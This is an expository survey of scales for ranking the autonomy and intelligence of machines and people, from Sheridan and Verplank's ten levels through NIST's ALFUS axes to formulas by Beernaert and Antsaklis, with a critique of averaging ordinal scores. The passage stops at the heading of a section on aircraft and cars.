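# Scales for comparing the autonomy and intelligence of machines and people

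## What autonomy and intelligence mean, and what a scale of either can do

A scale of autonomy ranks systems by how far they act without human help or permission. A scale of intelligence ranks them by how well they achieve goals. Engineers have published autonomy scales since the 1970s, most of which cover only one kind of machine. In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, the aerospace engineers Baker and Phillips (2025) note that cars, aircraft, drones, surgical robots, factories and telecommunications networks all have their own scales, usually with five or six steps, and add one for satellites. A few authors have tried the harder task of making a single scale for very different kinds of machines and for people.

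Whether a homing missile is more autonomous than a trainee doctor depends on what autonomy means. After launch, the missile tracks its target, steers and detonates without human input, but it can do nothing else. The doctor can take a history, read a scan and notice that the patient in the next bed looks worse than an hour ago, but needs a senior colleague's permission for many treatments. People who think of autonomy as freedom from supervision will call the missile more autonomous, while those who think of it as the ability to manage alone will probably choose the doctor. Their intelligence is also hard to compare, because the doctor copes with many more situations but the missile is far better at steering into a fast-moving aircraft.

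### Three senses of autonomy

Autonomy is confusing partly because the everyday word has two meanings. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), who study teams of people and robots, separate them in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. Self-sufficiency is the degree to which something operates without outside help. A Roomba is self-sufficient at vacuuming a room because it does so unassisted. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control. The Mars rover had little self-directedness because NASA's engineers controlled it closely, regardless of what it could have done alone.

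A three-way split works better for comparing systems. *Autonomous capability* is what a system or person can do without help, *granted autonomy* is what they are allowed to do without approval, and *observed autonomy* is how independently they act in practice. Autonomous capability is roughly self-sufficiency, and granted autonomy is roughly self-directedness. Observed autonomy is a separate category because people often use less freedom than they have.

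Capability, permission and actual use differ in Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a group that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, that the model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The default settings require the user to approve every action. New users switch to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they do so in more than 40%. In actual use, the median turn, from the moment the program starts work to the moment it stops, lasts around 45 seconds, and one turn in a thousand runs longer than about 42 minutes.

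METR's five-hour figure and the 42-minute turn length measure different things, so the difference between them is not a measure of unused autonomy. METR's figure measures the difficulty of a task, in human working time, under idealised conditions with no human taking part. The turn length is machine running time, which a faster model would shorten while doing the same work. Anthropic still concludes that people grant models less latitude than the models can handle. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits were changing as well as the models. This evidence supports the existence of a gap but does not establish its size.

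Many published scales mix capability with permission. In Baker and Phillips's scale for spacecraft, the step from level 1 to level 2 mostly adds capability. The craft can now reason and plan, forecasting risks and working out how to respond, but it still has no authority to act. The step to level 3 mostly adds permission, by letting the craft carry out those plans without approval from the ground. A satellite might therefore be stuck at level 2 because its software is weak or because its operators are cautious.

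The missile has almost complete granted autonomy between launch and impact but can do only one job, whereas the trainee can do many kinds of work but has little granted autonomy.

### Automatic, automated and autonomous

Writers often use *automatic*, *automated* and *autonomous* loosely. Where they do distinguish them, an automatic device gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger, an automated process uses machinery to do work that people would otherwise do, and an autonomous system chooses among courses of action based on its circumstances. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh, 2020) adopts a distinction drawn by Stenger and colleagues, in which an automatic system carries out a pre-programmed task and cannot weigh options against its surroundings. An autonomous system selects among several possible sequences of action, using what it currently knows about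 its own state and its surroundings.

The standard test case is the thermostat, which switches a heater on when the room cools to one temperature and off when it warms to another. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) compares it with an automatic train shuttle, a chess-playing robot, a soccer-playing robot and a driverless car. Sifakis, a computer scientist, classes the thermostat as automated but not autonomous, because its designer specified the whole controller in advance for a fixed set of goals and the temperature reading needs no interpretation. The chess robot has to extract the position from camera images and choose a strategy, because no one has written out a response to every position. The soccer robot has to do this in real time while players move. The car meets an unpredictable number of other road users whose goals may conflict with its own. Sifakis defines autonomy as the capacity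 to achieve coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment. It combines five functions: perceiving, keeping an up-to-date model of the surroundings, choosing goals, planning, and adapting its own behaviour through learning and reasoning.

Other papers classify the thermostat differently. *Riskyishness and Pinocchio's Search for a Comprehensive Taxonomy of Autonomous Entities*, a pilot study by Wagner, Źakowska and colleagues (2020), treats a technology as autonomous if it interacts with its environment and reacts to stimuli from it. Its examples include the smart refrigerator and the Apple Watch, and a thermostat would also qualify. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, by Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025), describes a sliding scale from the automation of repetitive tasks to complete autonomy, with no dividing line. It treats the thermostat as an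 ordinary control loop, the kind of thing that autonomy directs. On this account, a robot vacuum cleaner's autonomy lies in replacing a person's decisions about when and where to clean, since the machine already did the vacuuming.

These disagreements about thermostats seem to come from using the word for different purposes more than from factual errors. Sifakis wants to know what makes some systems hard to build, so he draws the line where a machine has to interpret and choose. Wagner and colleagues want consumers to be able to judge the risk of anything they bring home, so their definition has to include simple gadgets. Baker and colleagues are adding decision-making to spacecraft piece by piece, so degrees of autonomy are more useful to them than a single cutoff.

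### Intelligence, capability and generality

"Intelligent" has the same problem. In *What is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) finds that engineers call a machine intelligent on three grounds: it uses AI methods, it pursues goals effectively, or it reproduces human cognitive abilities. He objects that defining intelligence by AI methods is circular, since they are called AI methods because they were designed to produce intelligent behaviour. There is also no agreement on which human abilities to use for comparison.

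Goal-based definitions of intelligence are attractive for comparing unlike things because they depend only on behaviour. Molina quotes several. The roboticist James Albus defines intelligence as selecting actions that make success more likely in an uncertain environment, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as achieving complex goals in complex environments, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the optimal use of limited resources to achieve goals. All three concern *how well a system or person achieves goals across different tasks and conditions*. This has two parts. *Capability* at a task is how well the system does that task, and *generality* is the range of different tasks it does well. The two can vary separately, as with the missile, which has high capability but almost no generality.

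Molina points out that the measure of success depends on the task, so scores on different tasks don't share a unit. To combine them into an overall score, someone has to choose which tasks to include and how much each counts.

Autonomy depends just as much on the choice of task, and almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military competition in which driverless vehicles had to navigate a set course. A vehicle could be fully autonomous on the course but unable to go to the store for groceries. Some entries could follow a road but not deal with traffic, and these would be fully autonomous if the task were only to drive on an empty road.

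A system can be high on autonomy and low on intelligence. A thermostat runs for years without anyone approving its decisions, and it understands nothing about the room. Conversely, a program that diagnoses many diseases from scans better than most specialists may only ever make recommendations. Sifakis would dispute the first case. He calls autonomy "a kind of broad intelligence", and his definition requires adaptation, so a very autonomous but very unintelligent system is close to a contradiction. The disagreement is mostly about which sense of autonomy is meant. People can give any system permission to act, so granted autonomy can be high where intelligence is low.

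### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Most later scales of automation levels derive from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank judged that fully autonomous undersea robots were out of reach at the time, and looked for ways to give a human operator some of the benefit of a computer. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed the levels to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The original table ran to three pages. Nearly everyone reproduces a condensed version, which in substance is as follows.

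| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision and takes every action, without the computer's help. |
| 2 | The computer sets out all the options. |
| 3 | The computer cuts the options down to a few. |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves. |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. |
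| 7 | The computer acts, then always tells the person. |
| 8 | The computer acts, and tells the person only on request. |
| 9 | The computer acts, and determines for itself whether to tell the person. |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, and disregards the person. |

Johnson and colleagues note that the original title restricted the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", a detail the short version leaves out. Level 10 meant full control of one decision, but later researchers applied it to whole missions. Read as written, the table puts a thermostat at or near level 10 for the one decision it makes, because the levels describe who decides and who is told about it, not how good the decision is.

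Johnson and colleagues also show that how autonomous a machine is depends on which sense of autonomy is used. In their example, a slightly altered level 6, the computer works out the options, selects one, warns the person in time to be stopped, and then acts. The machine is semi-autonomous according to its level number, but it is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, since it can do all the work of the task. It has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, because the person initiates and directs everything.

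Three simpler terms describe much of the same scale. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until the person does something, as at levels 1 to 5. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as at level 6. A human is *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene in time, as at level 10. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to place, since a report after the fact is useful only if there is still something to halt or undo. Claude Code's users seem to move from in the loop towards on the loop as they gain experience. Anthropic found that experienced users approve fewer actions individually than newcomers but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

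A single number for a whole system also does not show which functions are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore distinguished four kinds of function that a designer can automate to different extents: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. A hospital monitor might gather and analyse data without help but leave every choice of treatment to the doctor.

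### What the numbers permit

People do arithmetic with numbered levels, but whether the result means anything depends on the kind of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the usual classification of scales in 1946.

On an *ordinal* scale, the numbers show only the order of the items. Any relabelling that keeps the order is equally good, so one can rank items and find the middle one, but not meaningfully average or multiply their scores. An *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. Differences and averages are meaningful on this scale, but ratios are not. For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the two differ by under 4% in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. A *ratio* scale, such as length or duration, has equal steps and a zero that means "none", and "twice as much" is meaningful only on this kind of scale.

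Sheridan and Verplank's levels are ordinal at best (Johnson and colleagues doubt even that). The engineer Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), incidentally shows why averaging them is unreliable. He and his colleagues found that an important level was missing between 6 and 7, and he lists it as 6.5. Suppose machine A handles three decisions at levels 1, 7 and 7, and machine B handles its three at 5, 5 and 6. B looks more autonomous on average, at 5.3 to A's 5.0. If we renumber the scale from 1 to 11 to give the missing level a whole number, A's scores become 1, 8 and 8, B's stay the same, and A leads by 5.7 to 5.3, although neither machine has changed. The medians, which use only the order, put A ahead both times.

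Researchers have published averages of such scores. Anthropic had its model rate the autonomy of nearly a million individual actions from 1 to 10 and reported the mean for each group of similar actions: 8.0 for automated checks on whether a system is healthy, 3.2 for retrieving patients' medical records. Averaging assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 7 to 8, which nobody has established. This probably does little harm when the means are this far apart, but a difference of a few tenths would deserve no weight. Wagner and colleagues make a stronger assumption. They score a large truck 4 out of 4 for size and remote data storage 4 out of 4 for storage, and treat both as four units of the same quantity, which they call "riskyishness", although the scores establish only that each item is at the top of its own list.

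Turn length measures time on a ratio scale, so a 42-minute turn is 56 times as long as a 45-second one. But a program that runs 56 times as long is not necessarily 56 times as autonomous, and Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy.

Sifakis's five functions yield a partial order, in which some pairs of agents have no ranking, and he proposes it only for agents that pursue identical goals. If one car perceives better and another plans better, neither ranks above the other until somebody decides how to weigh perception against planning.

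### What people want a common scale for

Researchers want a scale so that they can compare rival designs. MahmoudZadeh and colleagues call a common standard necessary for fair comparison of ideas about autonomy in unmanned vehicles. Baker and Phillips want levels for talking to lawmakers, officials and the public, and they copied the structure of the car and aircraft scales so that those audiences would find it familiar. A few ordered labels are enough for that, and a regulator can assign duties based on them if the boundaries are clear. A buyer who wants to know whether twice the price brings twice the autonomy needs a ratio scale, and none of the scales above is one.

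Deciding what to permit a machine to do is the most demanding use of a scale. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* records criticism that the original ten levels gave designers no guidance, and replies that the 1978 report did not present them as guidance. A rule such as "nothing below level 4 may act without approval" can work with an ordinal scale, because it requires only that the levels be in the right order. But the rule is circular if level 4 simply means that the machine already acts without approval. The levels must be based on a measure of what the machine can do unaided, taken in conditions like those in which it will work.

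## The NIST axes of mission, environment and independence, and their extension to people

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement standards, held a workshop in 2000 on measuring the intelligence of machines. A. Meystel drafted the workshop's white paper, *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, and more than twenty other researchers edited or added to it. They complained that after thousands of person-years of research nobody had a way to evaluate the field's progress, and that a company buying an intelligent system could not tell which one would suit it best.

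### Separate scores for performance and intelligence

The white paper proposed describing each machine with two vectors, which are lists of numbers with one entry per property. The vector of performance covers what the machine achieves. A designer specifies the required outputs, which define a zone of acceptable results. Testing the machine produces a measured vector, and the designer checks how far it falls inside the zone. A climate-control system, for example, might have to keep the temperature within one interval and the humidity within another. The designer needs no common unit for the two because each has its own limits.

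The vector of intelligence covers the properties that make good performance possible. Meystel and his colleagues list 25 candidate entries, including how far back the machine's memory reaches, how many objects it can store, how far ahead it plans and how quickly it responds. Higher values are not always better. For example, a machine that links every object in its memory to too many others will solve problems more slowly, so they add an entry for the ability to choose the best depth of association. Other entries, such as the number of variables in the problem, describe the task rather than the machine. The list has no weights and few units, and the contributors admit they are "still in limbo" about what to measure.

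It makes sense to keep the intelligence and performance vectors separate, because a more intelligent machine can do a job worse. A crude thermostat can hold a room at the right temperature indefinitely. A much more intelligent controller may do this worse because it starts adjusting the humidity and looking for patterns in the user's past commands, unasked. If a buyer only wants a steady temperature, the controller scores higher than the thermostat on intelligence but lower on performance.

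The cleverer controller is worth having when the job is harder to specify. In the white paper's main example, a hotel's climate system starts with no information about what its guests find comfortable. It records when they switch on the fan or the cooling, learns each guest's preferences, and gradually needs fewer corrections. The contributors count this drop in human intervention as an increase in autonomy. The hotel's owner could also ask for lower energy bills, so the system would have to use as little energy as possible while keeping complaints below some level. The contributors call such a system "subserviently autonomous" because it controls its own behaviour but takes all its goals from people.

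One contributor, L. Fogel, suggested measuring intelligence by the diversity of purposes a system can achieve across a range of environments, which is close to generality as described in the previous section. He also argued that performance has no absolute measure, because the same accomplishment may be valuable to one person and nearly worthless to another. The group hoped that engineers would eventually be able to start from a performance target and work out the cheapest set of intelligent abilities that would meet it, but gave no method for doing so.

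### The three axes of ALFUS

In July 2003, specialists in unmanned vehicles from US government agencies and their contractors began holding workshops to define levels of autonomy. Their first client was the Army's Future Combat Systems program, which was planning a large family of military robots. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2004) collected the group's definitions. After 17 workshops, the second volume (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presented the model itself. Messina and Albus had edited the white paper of 2000, which took its definition of intelligence from Albus. According to Huang's revised edition of the first volume, the group later formed a subcommittee on performance measures within the Society of Automotive Engineers.

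ALFUS defines autonomy as a machine's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to reach the goals people assign it. ALFUS applies to powered machines that act on the physical world with no human operator aboard. It explicitly excludes missiles, rockets and artillery but includes "unattended munitions".

Huang and colleagues use a washing machine to explain why they measure autonomy on three axes. The machine needs no human help during a wash cycle, but nobody would call it highly autonomous, because its job and conditions are simple. They therefore score a machine on the missions it can perform, the environments it can perform them in, and how little human help it needs. They call the combination *contextual autonomous capability*.

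In 2004 the group used all three factors to define a machine's "level of autonomy". By 2007 it used that phrase only for independence from humans, and treated mission and environment as the context. A washing machine could therefore have a very high level of autonomy in the 2007 sense but very little contextual autonomous capability.

**Mission complexity** covers how many subtasks and decisions a mission involves, how closely they depend on one another, how many kinds of knowledge the mission requires, and how much the machine must collaborate with others. One metric is the percentage of the mission that the machine can carry out without a plan made in advance. A large mission for several teams is usually complex, but a job for one vehicle is also complex if it involves enough uncertainty. Huang and colleagues give the examples of driving through busy traffic and identifying one person in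 a large city.

**Environmental complexity** includes terrain, weather, obstacles and radio interference. The group's main idea for a general measure is to divide the number of choices open to the robot by the number that would achieve its objective. On miles of flat, harmless ground, every direction is acceptable, so the result is 1. If a robot could move in 12 directions and only 3 were safe, the result would be 4. If no choice works, the environment is infinitely complex. The ratio does not measure how hard a correct choice is to carry out, so a railway line and a tunnel through rubble can both score 1. Huang and colleagues therefore add a grade of difficulty, under which a bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle would count as highly restrictive.

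**Human independence** covers the share of mission time during which people intervene, the share of the plan they prepare beforehand, the operator's workload, and the kind of instruction the machine needs. Instructions range from assigning a whole mission at the top of the scale, through setting tactical goals or a route, to controlling individual motors at the bottom. The group considered using Sheridan and Verplank's levels as another metric on this axis but had not decided.

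For people who want a summary rather than dozens of metrics, Huang and colleagues describe reference points on a scale from 0 to 10. The table below condenses them.

| Reference point | Mission | Environment | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Several teams collaborate, and the machines do all the planning in real time | Very few workable choices, with the most change and risk | Human interaction approaches zero |
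| 7 | A team collaborates, with much real-time planning | Highly dynamic and adversarial | People set strategic goals and interact for 6–35% of the time |
| 4 | One vehicle performs tasks, with limited real-time planning | Dynamic but simple | People approve decisions and interact for 36–65% of the time |
| 1 | Subsystems perform basic skills | Static and simple | People make the decisions and interact for 66–95% of the time |
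| 0 | The simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |

### From metrics to a level

To score a machine, an evaluator chooses the relevant metrics and breaks the mission into subtasks. The evaluator scores each of the smallest subtasks on every metric and averages those scores, then averages the results for each larger task until the whole mission has a score on each axis.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a mission to scout a route. One subtask, moving to a position at a safe distance from the objective, scores 6 on one measure of mission complexity, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. Its combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

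They divide by the number of metrics instead of the sum of the weights, so the result is not a true weighted average. Dividing by the sum, 2.2, would give 7.1. With their method, a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics would get 11, above the scale's maximum of 10. They leave open whether weights should add up to a fixed total, and elsewhere recommend using only weights of 0 and 1 until there are guidelines, which would make the score 7. These differences are small, but they come from two metrics on one subtask, and a full mission has many subtasks and metrics.

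Averaging also hides weaknesses. Suppose a vehicle scores 8 for its tactical behaviour and 2 for its perception. The average is 5, but a vehicle that can't see what is in front of it can't use sophisticated tactics. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest taking the lower score in such cases. Somebody must then decide which abilities can compensate for one another, and the answer will differ between missions.

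The same problem arises when an evaluator combines the axes. Huang and colleagues ask whether a designer should regard three profiles as equivalent when their scores for mission, environment and independence each add up to 15: 5, 5, 5; 2, 5, 8; and 7, 2, 6. They leave the question for later research, and they report a general consensus that a single index would be oversimplified. They also say that the steps between levels may be unequal, so the scale is ordinal and the sums have no fixed meaning. The profile is more useful because it would show, for instance, that the designer of the 7, 2, 6 machine had given up difficult terrain for harder missions.

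The metric of human intervention time can also make a faster vehicle look much less independent than a slower one that needs the same amount of help. Suppose two vehicles each need ten minutes of help to survey the same area. One takes 100 minutes, so people intervene for 10% of the mission, which is in the band for level 7. The other takes 25 minutes, so people intervene for 40%, which is in the band for level 4. Cautious operators would have a similar effect, because they intervene when they do not need to. The ratio measures observed autonomy, and an evaluator can infer autonomous capability from it only by knowing why people intervened.

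The group also could not settle whether a score should mean the same thing for every machine. Its members asked whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous robot. On the independence axis alone it might, since neither has an operator. Environmental scores are also hard to compare, because which terrain is difficult depends on the vehicle. A large vehicle can cross a wide ditch that would stop a small one, but can't use a narrow bridge that the small one can. Huang and colleagues suggest comparing machines within a category, such as aircraft or off-road vehicles, and say that comparisons between programs "might or might not be feasible".

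ALFUS is best understood as a method for building a scale. RoboticLab's teaching page *Autonomy levels* describes it as a way of combining several tests into a level, not as a test in itself. Each user chooses the metrics, the weights and often the definitions of the levels, so a score of 7 from one project need not match a 7 from another. In *Standardizing Measurements of Autonomy in the Artificially Intelligent*, Hudson and Reeker (2007) were still calling for a classification that all scientists could use.

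### Scoring the machine without a mission

Testing a robot on full missions is expensive, and the result applies only to those missions and places. In *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level*, Durst, Gray and Trentini (2013) proposed testing the robot's components instead. They divide an unmanned system into the parts of a general architecture and test each part on its own and during development. They then combine the results into one number, the *non-contextual autonomous potential*, which ranges from fully non-autonomous to fully autonomous.

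The advantage is that an engineer can score a robot before anyone decides where to send it. Two manufacturers can also compare their robots without first agreeing on a mission, its subtasks and their weights, which is most of the work in ALFUS.

But good components don't guarantee a good system. A camera may recognise obstacles reliably on a test bench but fail in dust, or deliver its results too slowly for the planner to use at full speed. Huang and colleagues had already warned that a collection of isolated functions might not make a system autonomous. Choosing the tests also brings back some of the context that the model is meant to remove. For example, a sensor might need to see 50 metres in a warehouse but 500 in a desert. "Potential" is a fair name for the result, which could help an engineer choose between platforms but is weak evidence that either will manage unaided in a particular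 place.

### Extending the axes to people

The ALFUS definitions exclude people, but workshop participants disagreed on a point that affects whether the axes could cover them. Some argued that a mission's complexity depends on who carries it out, because people and machines break the same job into different steps. Others replied that a mission's requirements are the same whoever performs it. If the second group is right, an evaluator could give a person and a robot the same mission in the same environment and compare how much help each needed.

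*Quantifying Turing* (2021) presents the System-agnostic Quantification of Autonomy Levels (SQuAL) as a revision of NIST's contextual model that applies to humans as well as computers. According to the abstract, SQuAL assesses a system's performance against three orthogonal metrics. Each metric should therefore be able to change without changing the others. The NIST group never achieved this with its axes. When enemy vehicles appear on a road, for example, both the environment and the mission become more complex, and the group had no rule for deciding on which axis to count the change.

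SQuAL also divides autonomy into *executive autonomy*, which is how independent a system is while it carries out a mission, and *developmental autonomy*, which is how independent it is while preparing for one. A robot that drives a route unaided after engineers have spent a month mapping it has high executive autonomy but low developmental autonomy. A courier who looks at a map and sets off has high levels of both. ALFUS combines the share of the plan that people prepare in advance and their interventions along the way into one axis, so a score on that axis could hide the month of mapping.

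The comparison with people depends on how far back preparation is counted. An experienced doctor is almost entirely independent if preparation means only getting ready for today's job. But the doctor had years of help from teachers and senior colleagues in learning the profession, and if that counts, a machine's training would have to count in the same way. Defining preparation this broadly would lower everybody's score for developmental autonomy, but it would also give credit to a person or machine that could learn a new job unaided.

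SQuAL can compare different kinds of system, but the abstract limits its comparisons to systems "performing comparable sets of missions". It could compare a human courier with a delivery robot that serves the same streets, but not an anti-aircraft missile with a trainee doctor, because those two have no missions in common.

### Independence and task complexity in one formula

Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, offer an explicit equation for autonomy. They combine mission and environment into a single property, the complexity of the task, and calculate autonomy as

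A = I × (1 − e^(−C/λ))

Here *A* is autonomy, *I* is independence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *C* is task complexity, which starts at 0 and has no upper limit. Lambda (λ) is a benchmark of complexity that represents the state of technology at the time, and e is about 2.718. The part in brackets is 0 when the task has no complexity and approaches 1 as complexity grows. A system therefore needs both independence and a complex task to score highly. A hammer scores 0, and no system can reach 1.

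To measure independence, the evaluator draws a network of everything involved in the task, including people, and lists the interactions between them. A system's independence is the share of interactions it starts, and these shares add up to 1 across the network. The evaluator can also weight each interaction, for example by how long it lasts.

Beernaert and colleagues use a capsule coffee machine as an example. The user takes a capsule and a cup, puts them in place, turns the machine on and selects the strength, for a total of 35 seconds of interaction. The machine heats the water, brews the coffee and dispenses it. Some of these steps involve more than one object, such as the water and the capsule, and each object counts separately, so the machine's interactions total 90 seconds. The machine's independence is therefore 90 of the 125 total seconds, or 72%, and the user's is 28%.

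They then set the task complexity at 0.5 for the machine and 1 for the user, who has more choices to make, and set λ at 1. The machine's autonomy is 0.72 × (1 − e^(−0.5)) = 28.3%, and the user's is 17.7%.

A designer can raise the machine's score in two ways. If the machine fetches its own capsule and cup, the user only has to turn it on and choose a strength, and the machine's independence rises to 98.2%. If the machine also identifies the user and selects the coffee, it takes over the more complex task, so the machine and the user swap complexity values in the calculation.

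| Design | Machine's independence | Machine's autonomy | User's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 28.3% | 17.7% |
| Fetches capsule and cup | 98.2% | 38.6% | 1.1% |
| Selects the coffee | 72.0% | 45.5% | 11.0% |
| Does both | 98.2% | 62.1% | 0.7% |

The two changes together add 33.8 percentage points, more than the 27.5 that they add separately, because the formula multiplies independence by complexity.

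The decimal places are misleading, though, because the complexity values are guesses, assigned by a method that Beernaert and colleagues call subjective. An evaluator who gave the original machine's task a complexity of 1 would score the machine at 45.5%, the same score it gets after the redesign that lets it choose the coffee. Beernaert and colleagues define complexity as the number of possible ways to execute a task, but they acknowledge that this leaves out uncertainty, for which they had not found a suitable measure.

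Weighting interactions by time causes the same problem as it does in ALFUS. If the coffee machine took 45 seconds longer to heat the water, it would count as more autonomous, with its independence rising from 72% to 79%, because it would account for a larger share of the total time. Weighting interactions by how critical they are would avoid this, but the evaluator would also have to judge how critical each one is.

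The benchmark λ makes scores fall as technology improves. Beernaert and colleagues give the example of a system with an independence of 0.5 and a task complexity of 2.5, which has an autonomy of 0.46 when λ is 1. If λ doubles, the score falls to 0.36, although the system works as before. They think this matches the way people talk, since the earliest washing machines seemed autonomous and today's seem merely automatic. But it is awkward for a lasting scale, because the score of a doctor whose work had not changed in twenty years would also fall as engineers built better machines.

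The curve also flattens at the top. Once complexity reaches five times the benchmark, the part of the formula in brackets is above 0.99, so any further complexity makes almost no difference to the score. The formula is therefore better at distinguishing coffee machines from vacuum cleaners than at distinguishing two systems that both do very difficult work. For those systems, the score is almost the same as independence alone.

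Intelligence does not appear in the equation. Beernaert and colleagues regard it as a tool for increasing autonomy or performance, and they cite the US Air Force researcher Bruce Clough, who argued that a bacterium is more autonomous than a toddler, although far less intelligent. They also assume that every system they evaluate already performs well enough. Without that assumption, a designer could give a useless machine complete freedom over a complicated task and claim that it was almost perfectly autonomous.

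### Goals and uncertainty

Antsaklis, an electrical engineer who works on control systems, measures autonomy by what a system can achieve and how much can go wrong while it does so. Antsaklis (2019), in *Defining Autonomy and Measuring its Levels*, calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can achieve all of those goals in the presence of all of those uncertainties, without outside intervention. Its level of autonomy is

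L = M_G × M_U

where M_G is a measure of the goals and M_U is a measure of the uncertainties.

His main example is cruise control. An ordinary system holds a car at a steady speed provided the road isn't too steep. If engineers add a camera that sees a hill coming and changes gear, the car achieves the same goal on more roads, so M_U rises. If they also make the car keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front, M_G rises too. A train between airport terminals has a worthwhile goal, but the rails remove most of the uncertainty, whereas a car in a city has to deal with pedestrians, traffic lights and other drivers.

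In ALFUS terms, the goals correspond roughly to the mission and the uncertainties to the environment. Human independence becomes a condition instead of a score, since a goal counts only if the system reaches it without help. If a driver has to take over in heavy rain, heavy rain is not among the uncertainties the car can handle. This avoids measuring minutes of intervention, but evaluators have to find out what each system can do when nobody steps in.

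The definition also applies to organisms and organisations, and would apply just as easily to a person. Antsaklis describes a team that completes its work despite absences and broken equipment without calling on the general manager, and a bacterium that can reach a light by itself unless an unexpected obstacle blocks its path.

Two systems are easy to compare when one can do everything the other can and more. If two cars have the same goals and one can handle every condition the other can, plus snow, it is more autonomous, and the comparison needs no weights or units. But if only one can handle snow and only the other can handle unmarked roads, the ranking depends on the weight given to each condition, as it depends on weights with Sifakis's five functions. Different goals make comparison harder, as Antsaklis acknowledges. He says that a measure of goals should reflect their number, importance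 and complexity, and a measure of uncertainties their number, size and frequency, but these are factors to consider, not a method of calculation. Even counting goals is unreliable, because "drive safely" could be counted as one goal or divided into fifty.

Multiplying the two measures also gives very different systems the same level. A system that is versatile in easy conditions (goal measure 10, uncertainty measure 2) gets the same level as one that does a narrow job almost anywhere (goal measure 2, uncertainty measure 10), because both products are 20.

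Designers can specify a system's level of autonomy during development, but operators and observers have had no way to measure it in the field, according to *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024), which cites earlier work by Antsaklis and Rahnama on how hard autonomy is to measure. A system may turn out to be more or less autonomous in use than its designers stated, and neither is desirable. The paper therefore aims to predict the level from behaviour that an observer can see. Under Antsaklis's definition, observers would need to see the system in a wide range of conditions, because watching a car only on dry roads doesn't show how it handles snow.

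### Independence from an operator and from everyone else

All of these measures concern help with a particular task, but a person's autonomy can also mean not having to rely on anybody else at all. One informal proposal is to take an activity and identify the other agents it depends on. A person can open a door without anyone else, but switching on a light depends on the people who run the power stations and maintain the grid, so the person cannot do it autonomously, even though nobody helps them press the switch.

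For example, a hiker with a satellite navigation device depends on whoever operates the satellites, who could degrade the signal or stop maintaining the system. A hiker who uses a map and compass instead depends on the Earth's magnetic field, which no one can withdraw, and on a map that its maker can't take back. The proposal makes an exception where there are so many suppliers, with such good reasons to continue, that they are effectively part of the environment. Plants are an example, because people depend on them for oxygen but they will not all stop producing it.

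The proposal scores this by counting how many of the activities needed for survival and a meaningful life a person can perform, then dividing by the physical space that the outside agents and equipment involved take up. Counting activities keeps a person from scoring well just by living with Stone Age technology, which requires few other people but allows little. The division is questionable, though, because physical space is a poor guide to dependence. A villager who relies on the only well for miles around may be more vulnerable than someone who navigates by a satellite network spread over a vast area but also owns a compass.

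NIST's human-independence axis covers the people who plan a mission, supervise it or step in to help, but not the people who maintain the infrastructure. A robot that follows satellite signals across a field without any instructions can score 10 for independence. ALFUS accounts for the satellites on its environment axis, where Huang and colleagues list satellite positioning among the aids that make an environment less complex. If the signal disappeared, the robot would face a more complex environment, but its independence score would fall only if an operator had to help.

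Two people can also rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of independence. A hiker who navigates alone by satellite has no supervisor but depends on the satellites' operator. An expedition member who navigates with map and compass relies on no outside equipment, but has little granted autonomy because the leader must approve every change of route. The hiker is more independent on NIST's axis but less independent on a measure of reliance on infrastructure.

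In Beernaert and colleagues' formula, the effect of a satellite signal on a device's independence depends on how the evaluator records it. If the evaluator records the signal as something the device reads from its surroundings, the interaction belongs to the device and raises its independence. If the evaluator records it as information from the satellite that makes the device change course, the interaction belongs to the satellite and lowers the device's independence. An evaluator who applies any of these measures to people and machines together has to decide beforehand whose help counts and apply the same rule to both, because otherwise a robot might lose points for using satellites when a person would not.

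## Aircraft and cars measured against pilots and drivers

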